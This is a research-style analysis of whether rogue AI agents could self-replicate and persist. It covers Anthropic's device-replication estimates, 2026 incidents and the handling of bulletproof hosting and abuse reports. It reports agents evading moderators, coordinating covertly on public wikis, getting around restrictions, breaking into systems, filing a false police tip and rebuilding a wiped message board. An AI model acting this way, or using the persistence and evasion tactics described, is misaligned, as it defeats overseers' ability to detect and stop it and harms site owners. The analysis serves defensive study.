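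Gulf News gives the likely doubling time as days, and Anthropic's estimates of set-up time suggest how many. At the speed of the television boxes, preparing a new device to run a model would take Qwen3.5-9B 28 to 51 hours and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. If that were the only delay, and each copy made one successor at a time, a population of Gemma copies would double every three to six days. Defenders would then have about four to nine days to remove each copy before they fell behind. An ordinary worm can infect tens of thousands of machines in minutes, which is too fast for defenders to match, but they could keep up with these copies if they knew about them.

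A model spread over 15 boxes is also fragile. In the simplest arrangement, every box holds part of the model, and losing one stops the copy until the agent finds a replacement. An owner who unplugged a box could therefore stop a copy without knowing it existed. If owners unplug 1 percent of the boxes each day, a set of 15 has an 86 percent chance of lasting a day intact but only about a 35 percent chance of lasting a week.

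### How much two million devices could do

Anthropic also estimated what such devices could do in a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak. At 15 devices per copy, the fleet could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B. Its total computing power would equal that of roughly 40 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre processor that first shipped in 2022. Tom's Hardware notes that even this estimate is generous, because the 15 boxes in the test shared a fast local network and had more memory than many cheap models do.

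Palisade gives the cost of two H100s as $5 to $8 an hour, so renting the same computing power as the two million devices, about 40 H100s, would cost $100 to $160 an hour. An agent that could get past an identity check, or find a host that didn't require one, would do far better to rent. The devices are therefore close to worthless as a source of computing power and would matter mainly as places to persist.

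Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take around 6,300 years of work by agents, even at the fastest set-up speed. The total is about right, but it makes the task sound less feasible than it is, because the agents would work in parallel. Reaching 133,000 copies from one takes about 17 doublings, or 12 weeks at five days each. A better reason for doubt is that this would require 12 weeks without interference. Spreading files of several gigabytes and keeping the pieces of a split model in contact would create a lot of traffic, which internet providers could easily detect, though it is less clear whether they would act on it.

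Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) that running a small model on cheap TVs "does not a security crisis make". He also saw more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". The capacity estimate supports his view on serious harm, since 40 processors are a tiny fraction of what an AI company uses, but it doesn't settle whether such a network could survive. Anthropic's researchers describe one possible form as a slow "digital slime mold", and Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* quotes their advice to prepare for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

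Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied worms and botnets since the early 2000s, expects self-replicating models to appear. But in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, he questions whether they will take the form or have the consequences that Anthropic describes. He points out that the test took place on an emulated network and that the devices were trivial to break into. Botnets such as Mirai, which disrupted much of the internet in 2016, already ran on many kinds of device, but their makers had to adapt the software to each kind by hand. Bailey thinks AI could do that work, though he doesn't think Anthropic demonstrated it convincingly.

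Bailey also objects to the term "self-replicating". He expects a real AI botnet to put a small program on most devices that would take instructions from elsewhere in the network. If he is right, defenders could concentrate on the fewer machines that run the model. He adds that misbehaving agents would struggle against devices with up-to-date software and good passwords. Anthropic suggests similarly traditional remedies, such as having internet providers warn customers whose devices are infected and restrict their connections. According to Engadget, this worked well against Mirai.

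Jessica Ji, a senior research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it was reasonable to consider the possibility after the summer's incidents, but she treated Anthropic's post as a hypothetical more than a prediction. She told Cyprus Mail that nobody yet knows how likely such an event is, only that the chance is neither zero nor one. The experiments also leave this open, because they measured what models can do in prepared conditions and don't estimate how likely a model is to do it elsewhere.

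Anthropic's one dated projection is that a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer could be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. It was too early to judge this at the end of October, when Engadget's experts still spoke of self-replicating models as a future development. One of them, Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have guessed the summer of 2027.

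Anthropic made its projection by extrapolating the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score of general ability, so the date is only an estimate of when small models will be as capable overall as those that passed its simplified test. One small model, Qwen3.6-27B, with 27 billion parameters, had already copied itself from machine to machine for Palisade in May, but under easier conditions. It ran on data-centre processors, with software that divided the work between two agents. No small model has yet completed the sequence reliably on a $55 box, and even doing so would not show how long its copies could last.

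### When the missing defenders matter

The table below compares the resistance in the four replication tests. "Hardened targets" are machines with ordinary protections in working order.

| Test | Identity checks | Hardened targets | Active defender | Long running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Yes, simulated, and every model failed | In part: some tasks protected the weights | None described | No, separate tasks |
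| *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, May 2026 | No | No, one easy flaw in each server | No | No, under three hours for the chain of four machines |
| Guan and colleagues, June 2026 | No, the worm took over machines | No, planted vulnerabilities | Apparently none | Seven days |
| Anthropic, October 2026, as told by Tom's Hardware | No, the agent took over devices | No, deliberately open devices | No | None reported |

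Whether leaving out a defender distorts an experiment's result depends on whether one would have appeared in reality. METR's Frontier Risk Report of 2026 found that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not withstand an active effort to shut them down. This suggests that the experiments exaggerate the danger in cases where someone would make that effort.

Let $s_0$ be an agent's chance of success when nobody acts against it, $s_1$ its chance when defenders act in time, and $a$ the probability that they do. Its overall chance is

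$$s = (1-a)\,s_0 + a\,s_1.$$

A test without defenders measures $s_0$, so it overstates the agent's real chance by

$$s_0 - s = a\,(s_0 - s_1).$$

Suppose an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time in a laboratory test, where nobody opposes it, and 5 percent of the time when defenders act. If defenders act in nine cases out of ten, its overall success rate is 12.5 percent, and the laboratory result is badly misleading. If they act in one case out of ten, the rate is 72.5 percent, close to the laboratory result.

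This reasoning doesn't justify the experiments' use of poorly protected targets. A patched server or a good password resists an intruder even if its owner isn't watching, so wherever such protections are common, $s_0$ itself is lower than the experiments suggest. An identity check also works when nobody suspects the customer, as long as the host does one. Weak enforcement mainly affects protections that need a person to notice something and respond.

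The experiments also understate what a rogue agent could do in some respects. Guan and colleagues left out concealment, Palisade did not tune its software or prompts for any particular open-weight model, and Anthropic's estimate for the television boxes excludes the better hardware that a real network might include. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that a mixture of models on different kinds of hardware would be a more realistic worst case.

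Researchers could estimate $s_1$ by repeating one of these tests with an ordinary security team on the network. They can't estimate $a$ in a laboratory, because it depends on what hosts, device owners and police do when a real complaint arrives, or when none does.

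## AI agents that went unnoticed on real websites and systems in 2026

The incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how often and how soon people notice an agent on a real system. In most of them, AI companies' agents strayed onto other people's websites or servers during training or testing, and the public learned of it weeks or months later.

Nearly all of these agents were misbehaving rather than rogue, so they never had to find computing power, earn money or survive a shutdown. The cases are evidence of how slowly people notice an agent and trace it to someone who can stop it, but they provide very little evidence of whether an agent could keep running by itself.

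### The agents on DseWiki

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. The wiki was about 25 years old and largely dormant. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, researchers known as the Nightingale collective, described the case on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*.

OpenAI had given the agents research questions to answer from the web. It intended them only to read websites, but a quirk of old wiki software let them post as well, according to the researchers' account in Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*. They apparently posted because they were short of time. A German news-agency report, *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, explains that the agents had far less time to answer from the second round onwards, and that some received questions that others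 had already answered. The agents used notes on the wiki to pass on answers and warn each other which questions might come next. They also exchanged ways around OpenAI's restrictions.

*OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises the researchers' timeline. The agents made their first attempts on 11 May, leaving test edits on another wiki's practice page, and first edited DseWiki successfully on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, and over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, an average of more than one a minute. By 19 June they had worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and they began making backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. They also opened an account with a username almost identical to an administrator's. The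 administrator could not delete pages as fast as the agents wrote them.

The activity dropped to zero on 22 June. Visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the site around 21 June. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researchers took this as evidence that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. The timing makes this likely, but OpenAI has confirmed only that the agents were its own, not when it learned of them. A last burst of edits on a different subject followed on 1 and 2 July, so if OpenAI did act in June, it probably missed some agents or later started others that behaved the same way.

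The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* describes moderators deleting pages in June, although it also says nobody noticed until late August. At least one person had clearly noticed by 2 June, nine days after the first successful edit, which is quick for a volunteer on a site that hardly anyone used. But the moderator could only delete pages, not switch off the agents, so the detection lag lasted until someone who could stop them found out. If OpenAI ended the activity, it had learned of it by 22 June at the latest, 42 days after the first attempts.

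An abuse report might have shortened that time. Public server logs pointed to Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, and about half of the usernames referred to OpenAI. A complaint to either company could have reached someone able to act, but it is unclear whether anyone complained. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that OpenAI had not been in touch, and declined to say whether he had contacted the authorities. DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

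Published counts of the agents' messages differ. tbreak attributes the figure of about 18,000 posts to the researchers' report and the figure of more than 15,000 edits to Reuters. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* also reports nearly 17,000 agent edits on DseWiki itself, so the 18,000 may include posts on neighbouring wikis. All three figures could be correct, because "more than 15,000" is only a minimum.

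The reported durations differ because people chose different end dates. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives six weeks, which matches the period from 11 May to 22 June. Accounts that give two months seem to include the edits of early July and round up from 52 days. Ars Technica also counts 3,700 author names on the posts. The number of agents may be different, since an agent could post under several names and the researchers had only the posts as evidence.

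The researchers found the wiki in late August. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, they had started looking for traces that other agents might have left on the internet. They asked Kimi K3, an open-weight model, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to, and its suggestions included old wikis.

OpenAI had known about the case for weeks by the time the researchers published, according to people who spoke to Reuters. If the researchers have interpreted the June visits correctly, it had known for more than ten weeks. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. It did report the case to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

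### Further finds on public websites

Other people found more sites within hours of the researchers' publication. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher from Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search the web for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group on the chat platform Discord. By 10 September the group had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

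Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups and could not verify every claim, but the people they spoke to agreed that the number was above ten. Some of the activity led back to Azure addresses. Volunteers had not traced most of the sites on the Swarmchasers' list to any company.

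Many of the traces that researchers found were small. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher had set up in 2008. On text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a single question on cancer statistics in Iowa. Some traces were conspicuous. Agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times, and in doing so wrote their queries for public data from an FBI crime-statistics service, along with somebody's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

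None of the hobby sites' owners answered Reuters, so it is unclear whether they noticed the agents. A moderator did step in on DseWiki, the wiki that the agents flooded. This is consistent with quiet agents escaping attention, but the owners of half-abandoned sites may also rarely check them.

The speed of these discoveries is good news for defenders. The traces had been public for months, and a search for a few distinctive names and phrases found many of them in under a week. In the simple growth model's terms, these agents had a shared weakness, because recognising some of them exposed others. The same search would have missed agents with different tasks and habits, and Von Arx told Reuters that "we have no idea how much is out there."

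The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own records and announced the results on 5 October. It believes OpenAI's agents sent millions of automated requests to its services and edited its wikis without approval, almost always in practice areas that ordinary readers don't see. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), a few edits looked like attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Wikimedia found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data.

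Some of that traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of Wikidata's query service in May. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* notes that OpenAI has not independently verified this. If this is true, the agents helped cause a visible failure at one of the best-known organisations on the web, and Wikimedia did not publicly link them to it for four or five months. Wikimedia complained about the effort required to investigate and attribute the activity. Server staff can see a surge of requests immediately, but working out who sent them is a separate job, and staff have little reason to do it once the service is running again.

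### Tencent's agents and other cases from the autumn

By late September the Swarmchasers were finding agents while they were still active. Between 28 September and 8 October they recorded 2,818 attempts by agents to get information from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents were looking up details such as which entrance visitors to a zoo usually take. When Amap blocked their routine requests, they tried going through other websites and using access keys they had found in public code. Most attempts still failed, according to The Indian Express' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, and the Swarmchasers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main protections against bots.

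The volunteers published a first account on 4 October, six days after the earliest attempt they recorded. Amap's automatic protections had resisted the agents from the start. Such protections can work without anyone knowing that the visitors are AI agents.

Finding out who ran the agents was harder. The volunteers added invisible text to their web page inviting agents to send questions to an inbox, and messages began arriving on 7 October. All 17 of the agents' inboxes that the volunteers inspected led to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, as TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’* describes. Several agents claimed to be Anthropic's Claude. The researchers thought this unlikely, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Agents Told Researchers They Were Claude. They Likely Weren't* points out that the link to Tencent was also based only on network addresses, the name of a proxy server and anonymous sources.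 On 16 October, Tencent confirmed the link, saying that the agents came from its tests of other companies' models and that it had found no sign of deliberate targeting or coordination.

Even a conversation with the agents had not revealed which model they were running on. The operator was a large company with a reputation to protect, and it also owned the cloud service. Volunteers would probably have made much less progress if the operator had been anonymous and its hosting company had ignored their messages.

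In another autumn case, the target itself noticed the agents. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for administrators' credentials and private records of its mathematics benchmark. A company called Trajectory Labs was running them in an experiment and had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, which relays a November report by the security news site BleepingComputer, reports that Epoch spotted the activity and set up a "hotline" for the agents to write to its staff. They sent 487 messages in three hours. When Trajectory Labs moved the experiment to a local copy of the website, some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real server. The company identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

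On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a less serious event from a few weeks earlier. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

### Break-ins and other incidents confirmed months later

Several agents gained access to real organisations' systems, and the public learned of it late. Between April and July, Claude models got onto the internet through a misconfigured test environment run by an outside company and accessed the systems of three organisations. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed these cases on 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In May, a Gemini model also broke into three companies by guessing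 passwords and using exposed credentials, according to Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. Google reportedly confirmed the incident months later.

It is unclear whether any of the six victims noticed the intruders before the AI companies came forward. An organisation with a guessable password may also have poor monitoring. If so, the organisations that were easiest for the agents to get into were also less likely to catch them.

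An OpenAI research agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, reportedly on 18 June. The Australian government reportedly heard of it on 10 September, 84 days later. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company classed two of them as "critical" but discovered and disclosed them only months later.

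On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia, submitted a federal form against instructions, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*). The tip was sent in July, so between 70 and 100 days passed before the public knew where it had come from. Because the tip was anonymous, the police probably could not tell that a program had written it.

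Long delays also appear in a larger collection of incidents. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, keeps a ledger of harmful acts by agents that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the ledger held 59 publicly reported incidents by 30 October, with a median of 70 days from the first act to disclosure. Only 12 percent of the disclosures identified the exact model and version. A company may find an incident within an hour and then spend two months investigating it or deciding what to say, so the 70 days do not measure how long detection took. But outsiders who might have checked their own systems for the same agents had to wait for the disclosure to hear about them.

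### An agent without a known owner

Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* opens with an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun. In February 2026, the agent submitted code to an open-source project, and when a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a post attacking him by name.

He noticed quickly because he was the target. But outsiders did not know who ran the agent or whose machine it was on, so he could not ask anyone to stop it. The site that hosts the project's code could have closed the agent's account there, but that would not have stopped the program.

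This makes MJ Rathbun the closest of the 2026 cases to a rogue agent. It may well not have been one, because an anonymous person could have been running it the whole time and been content with what it did. The maintainer couldn't tell an abandoned agent from one with a silent owner, and the difference would matter only to someone who could find the machine it ran on.

### The attack on Hugging Face

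In the most damaging incident, OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July while looking for ways to do well on a security test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July, concluded the next day that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR's review mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it did not examine how the board began.

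The board dated from around 8 May, and OpenAI had already discovered it once. In a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, the company said that the agents' changes to an internal file store had caused an outage on 4 July. The outage led staff to find out what the agents had been doing, about 57 days after the board first appeared. They wiped the system and rebuilt it, but within days the agents had recreated the board, even though OpenAI controlled every machine involved.

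Even quiet activity can be noticed quickly: DseWiki's moderator noticed the agents within nine days, when they had done little more than leave lists of links. DseWiki and Hugging Face differed more in what they could do next. Hugging Face is a well-known technology company that can investigate an intrusion and get attention when it announces one, while DseWiki had volunteers who deleted pages. The break-ins by Claude and Gemini also show that serious trespass does not guarantee prompt disclosure.

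### Detection lags compared

Where the only firm date is that of a disclosure or a later announcement, the lag in the table is an upper limit.

| Case | First act | Who noticed | Detection lag | Who ended it | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | February | The maintainer it attacked | Unknown | Unknown | February |
| Claude break-ins | April | Unclear | At most about four months | Unclear | 30 July |
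| DseWiki | 11 May (first successful edit 24 May) | A moderator by 2 June, outside researchers in late August | At most 42 days, if OpenAI ended it | Apparently OpenAI, on 22 June | 4 September |
| Wikimedia | By May | Wikimedia, in a later search | Unknown | Unknown | 5 October |
| Gemini break-ins | May | Unclear | Reportedly months | Unclear | Reportedly months later |
| Medicare portal | June, reportedly the 18th | Unclear | At most 84 days, on the reported dates | Unclear | September or later |
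| False murder tip | July | Unclear | At most 100 days | A single act | 9 October |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 8 days | OpenAI, after 19 July | 16 July |
| Tencent | 28 September or earlier | Swarmchasers, by 4 October | At most 18 days | Unclear, last recorded attempt 8 October | 4 October |
| Epoch AI | 20 October | Epoch AI | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November |

Only the Hugging Face case has a reasonably exact lag, which is eight days counted from the start of the break-in. OpenAI's lag was 57 days if counted from the first use of the message board. Several of the longest upper limits might be much lower if the companies published when they first knew. OpenAI had probably known about DseWiki since June, so for most of the summer the public didn't know about agents that had already stopped.

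### Cases nobody has found

The autumn cases were discovered faster than the spring ones. Detection may have improved, because more people were looking for such agents after July, but the same pattern would appear even if it hadn't. A list compiled in November can include an agent that first misbehaved in October only if somebody found it within a few weeks, while an agent that began in April could go unnoticed for more than six months and still be included.

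The true median time for an incident to surface is probably longer than Manifold's figure of 70 days, because its ledger leaves out incidents that had not yet surfaced. The ledger held 59 cases on 30 October and covers incidents up to September, so it could not include a September incident that took more than about two months to surface. In the same way, if half of a group of incidents surfaced after 30 days and the other half after 300, someone who looked after 100 days would find only the first half and report a typical delay of 30 days. Incidents that never surface would push the true median up further.

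The agents in the known cases also left an unusual amount of evidence. On DseWiki they wrote thousands of public messages, often under names that included "OpenAI". They discussed hiding their tracks, but their tasks depended on other agents being able to find the messages. An agent that didn't need to communicate with others could leave far less evidence for volunteers to search for. Such agents may not exist, and searches of public wikis would not show whether they do.

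OpenAI took weeks to notice agents on its own computers, even though it kept records of their work and had reason to investigate when a test gave strange results. OpenAI would have no such records of an agent on a rented or hijacked machine.

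## Measurements of permissive hosts and slow abuse handling

Hosting companies have hardly any experience with complaints about rogue AI agents, but they have received complaints about spam, fraud and break-ins for more than twenty years. Researchers have measured how long harmful sites stayed online, which gives some idea of how long a rogue agent could keep running on a rented server.

### How bulletproof hosting works

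Bulletproof hosts promise customers that they will ignore complaints. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance from nine government agencies in six countries, says that these hosts also do not respond in good faith to court orders, and that some demand burdensome paperwork before considering a takedown request from the police.

Early permissive hosts ran their own networks, which made them fairly easy to find. A network with an unusual concentration of criminal customers stood out, and the larger networks that connected it to the internet could cut it off. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) describes hosts that frequently changed suppliers, for example because a supplier had ended their contract over abuse complaints. To avoid being cut off, some hosts gave up their own networks and began renting servers from ordinary companies and reselling them. Their customers then shared a network with many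 legitimate ones, so a defender who blocked the whole network would block innocent people too.

### MaxiDed's seized records

Researchers usually have to study these hosts from outside. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) instead uses the internal database of one host, MaxiDed, whose servers Dutch and Thai police seized in May 2018. The Dutch investigators gave the researchers access to the database, which went back to January 2011 and included 66,886 orders. The researchers checked it against several outside sources, including a police wiretap.

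MaxiDed, a company registered in the Caribbean state of Dominica, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers that belonged to ordinary hosting companies. It owned no network and kept 20 percent of each sale. About a quarter of the 56,113 offers openly listed which kinds of abuse the customer could commit. Staff agreed to other kinds, such as controlling a botnet, in private chats.

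The servers came from 394 hosting companies, and fifteen of these supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers that MaxiDed sold. Pressure on those fifteen would probably have achieved little, because the merchants could have switched to the others. MaxiDed also had spare supply, since only about a fifth of its abuse-tolerant offers sold.

The trade was much less profitable than people had assumed. Permission to commit abuse raised the median price of a physical server from $95 to $146 a month, and of a virtual server (a share of a physical one) from $25 to $35. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over the whole period and kept about $280,000 before paying its staff. It lost money in 2017 and 2018. Its owners made far more, about $4.4 million in profit, from a file-sharing business they ran on MaxiDed's servers, partly without paying for them. Noroozian and colleagues conclude that even a small rise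 in costs could make a host like MaxiDed unviable.

MaxiDed's customers got less protection than the word "bulletproof" suggests. They paid in advance and got no refund if the company that owned the server shut it down early, though MaxiDed would set them up again for an extra fee. Complaints took down 15 to 23 percent of servers before their leases ended, depending on the type of use. Customers with the riskiest uses protected themselves by leasing for about a month at a time instead of three, so they lost a median of only six days when a server was shut down early.

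These figures give a rough removal rate. If 19 percent of the riskiest servers went down during a 31-day lease, the rate was about 0.7 percent a day, and a server had about an 81 percent chance of lasting thirty days. Servers for relaying traffic and sharing files went down less often, with 23 percent lost over 90 days, or about 0.3 percent a day. The rate for servers that were doing obvious harm was probably higher, because the totals must include some customers who had done nothing to prompt a complaint.

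Blocklists, which security groups publish so that others can refuse traffic from harmful addresses, did little to make up for this. Of 906 internet addresses that the researchers linked to MaxiDed's customers in 2017, the list that flagged the most, among those they checked, had flagged 40.

By the time of the raid, the police had been wiretapping MaxiDed's customer database for more than two years. Customers who chose MaxiDed because it tolerated abuse were therefore renting from a company under surveillance, although this did not get the servers switched off any sooner.

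### Sanctions and seizures in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the European Union sanctioned Stark Industries, a host that investigators had linked to Russian cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Dutch FIOD Seizes 800 Servers of Bulletproof Hoster Powering Russian Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that press coverage of leaked documents gave its owners about 12 days' warning, which they used to move the network's assets to a new Dutch company. The security firm GreyNoise found that the attack traffic moved to the new company between August and November without significant interruption.

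On 18 May 2026, Dutch financial investigators seized more than 800 servers and arrested two men accused of breaking the sanctions. Neither has been convicted. The sanctions had little effect on the servers for a year, until the raid.

First VPN Service sold ransomware gangs a way to hide where their attacks came from. European police and the FBI took down 33 of its servers in May 2026, and the United States imposed sanctions in July. The sanctions freeze any property the service has in the United States and generally forbid Americans to do business with it (Thubron, *The US just sanctioned a VPN for the first time*).

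Such a ban works only if the supplier knows who its customers are. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* alleges that the service's administrator used false identities to rent servers from companies that might otherwise have refused him over past complaints. So some hosts apparently do take a customer's record seriously when they recognise the customer.

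Virtualine is the clearest case of a host ignoring official warnings. In 2025 it boasted on a hacker forum that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (2026) reports that from January 2026, police in Germany, Canada and Australia, an American child-protection centre and a victim's lawyer warned Virtualine about child sexual abuse material on a customer's forum. According to prosecutors, it kept the forum online and helped the customer build another site. In March it began selling a protection plan under which it would move a customer's servers to a different shell company if the police made an official request.

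The US Justice Department announced the seizure of Virtualine's main domain on 28 October, about nine months after the first of those warnings. Dutch police raided a data centre and took dozens of physical servers, which ran hundreds of virtual ones, along with information on more than 3,000 customers. TechRadar's *FBI leads action to shut down Virtualine bulletproof service* reports that nobody had announced any arrests.

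Within hours, Virtualine was posting on a second domain, where it said that it could rebrand and carry on, perhaps in a day or less. That may have been bravado. The security firm Silent Push could still reach parts of the associated network, but very few other networks were carrying its traffic, which usually means that a host is in serious trouble. But Computer Crime Research Center's *FBI Seizes Domain of Bulletproof Hosting Provider Virtualine* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, said the operation had disrupted Virtualine but not shut it down.

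Silent Push had also counted 50 bulletproof hosts that lost their network numbers in the previous 12 months. These numbers identify a network to the rest of the internet. A host can recover quickly from losing one, since CISA says it can obtain a new number within two to five business days and move the same addresses to it.

Seizing a host's machines seems to work better than imposing sanctions or taking away its domain or number. One raid could remove every copy of an agent on those machines. But MaxiDed, Stark and Virtualine had operated openly for months or years before they were raided.

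CISA and its partners ask internet providers to act without waiting for a raid. Providers would keep and share lists of addresses they are confident are malicious, and block those addresses where this would not harm too many legitimate users. CISA and its partners also suggest that providers agree on a fixed blocking period, such as 90 days. The block would then start again unless the operator of the blocked network confirmed that the abusers had gone.

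All of this is voluntary, and it would not switch off an agent, because a blocked server keeps running. It could still hurt the agent, which needs to reach other computers to earn money or copy itself.

### Requests that cross borders

Foreign hosts can act quickly on takedown requests. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compared how long various kinds of harmful website stayed online. It found that companies could usually get phishing sites (fake copies of their own websites that collect customers' passwords) removed within hours of learning about them, even though the company, the server and the firm sending the complaint might be in three different countries. Complainants rarely went through police or courts. They wrote directly to whoever ran the server, and most administrators recognised the fraud and removed the site.

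Websites with images of child sexual abuse stayed online for an average of 30 days, even though the material is illegal almost everywhere. Moore and Clayton attribute much of the delay to how countries had divided up the work. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British body that takes reports from the public, could contact British hosts directly, and they reportedly removed the material within 48 hours. If the server was abroad, the foundation notified the police there, and perhaps a local hotline, but took no further action. Its staff said they would be "treading on other people's toes" if they wrote to the host.

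A foreign report typically went to a national police agency, which passed it to a local force, which then contacted the host. The report could be delayed at any stage. Police also have a reason to leave a site up for a while, to find and convict the people behind it. They made a similar choice with MaxiDed, which stayed in business during the two-year wiretap.

A host can increase the number of authorities involved by spreading its business over several countries. MaxiDed was registered in Dominica and had most of its abuse-tolerant servers in Moldova, with others in Russia, the United States, Ukraine and the Netherlands.

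A complaint about a rogue agent could take either route. An AI company or a group of volunteers could write directly to the host, as banks do, but this would help only if the host were willing to act on the complaint. If governments treated the matter as one for the police or the intelligence services, the request might instead pass through several national agencies, and its speed would depend on how urgent each agency considered it.

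### The course of an abuse report

If a fraudster had put a fake bank login page on a server rented through MaxiDed in 2017, the bank would have faced several obstacles in getting the page taken down.

A company has to discover a page that impersonates it before it can act, and companies miss many such pages. In January 2008, Moore and Clayton found 395 phishing sites on free hosting services that imitated two well-known brands of one e-commerce company. The company's own list contained 240 of them.

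The bank would then need to work out whom to write to. The public record for an internet address is supposed to show who controls it, but Noroozian and colleagues sampled MaxiDed servers at 22 reputable hosting companies and found that only 24 percent of the records named anyone further down the chain than the hosting company, and none named MaxiDed. The bank would therefore probably write to the company that owned the hardware, which might never have heard of MaxiDed.

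Staff at that company would have to understand the complaint. Phishing is easy to recognise when the whole fake page is on one machine. One gang split its operation between meaningless domain names, hijacked computers that relayed traffic and a hidden server, so the people handling each part could see nothing obviously wrong. Austria's domain registry at first refused to suspend the gang's domains. Even ordinary phishing was unfamiliar to many hosts in 2003, and complainants often had more success pointing out that the page used the bank's logo without permission.

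A host that understands a complaint must still decide whether to act on it. Two small experiments described by Moore and Clayton suggest that hosts often decide without checking the facts. In 2003, researchers at Oxford posted part of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which is long out of copyright, with one British and one American provider, then complained anonymously that it infringed copyright. The British provider removed the text. The American provider asked for a declaration on pain of perjury, which US law requires, and left the text up when the researchers would not give one.

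A Dutch group tried something similar with ten providers in 2004, and seven removed the text within three hours to three days. Some lost the first complaint and acted only after a reminder. Using the right legal form and following up seem to have mattered more than whether the complaint was valid, although neither experiment tested how a host would respond if its customer objected.

The company hosting the fake bank page might switch off the server. Otherwise it would pass the complaint down the chain to MaxiDed, which forwarded complaints to its customers, in this case the fraudster. In one recorded exchange, a customer admitted that he had been using his server to control hijacked computers and that this might be causing complaints. The staff reinstalled it for him within minutes. In another, they offered to restore a suspended server for an "abuse fee" of $300.

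Removal does not always last either. Moore and Clayton found that criminals broke into 22 percent of the hijacked machines again within 24 weeks, usually because nobody had fixed the original flaw.

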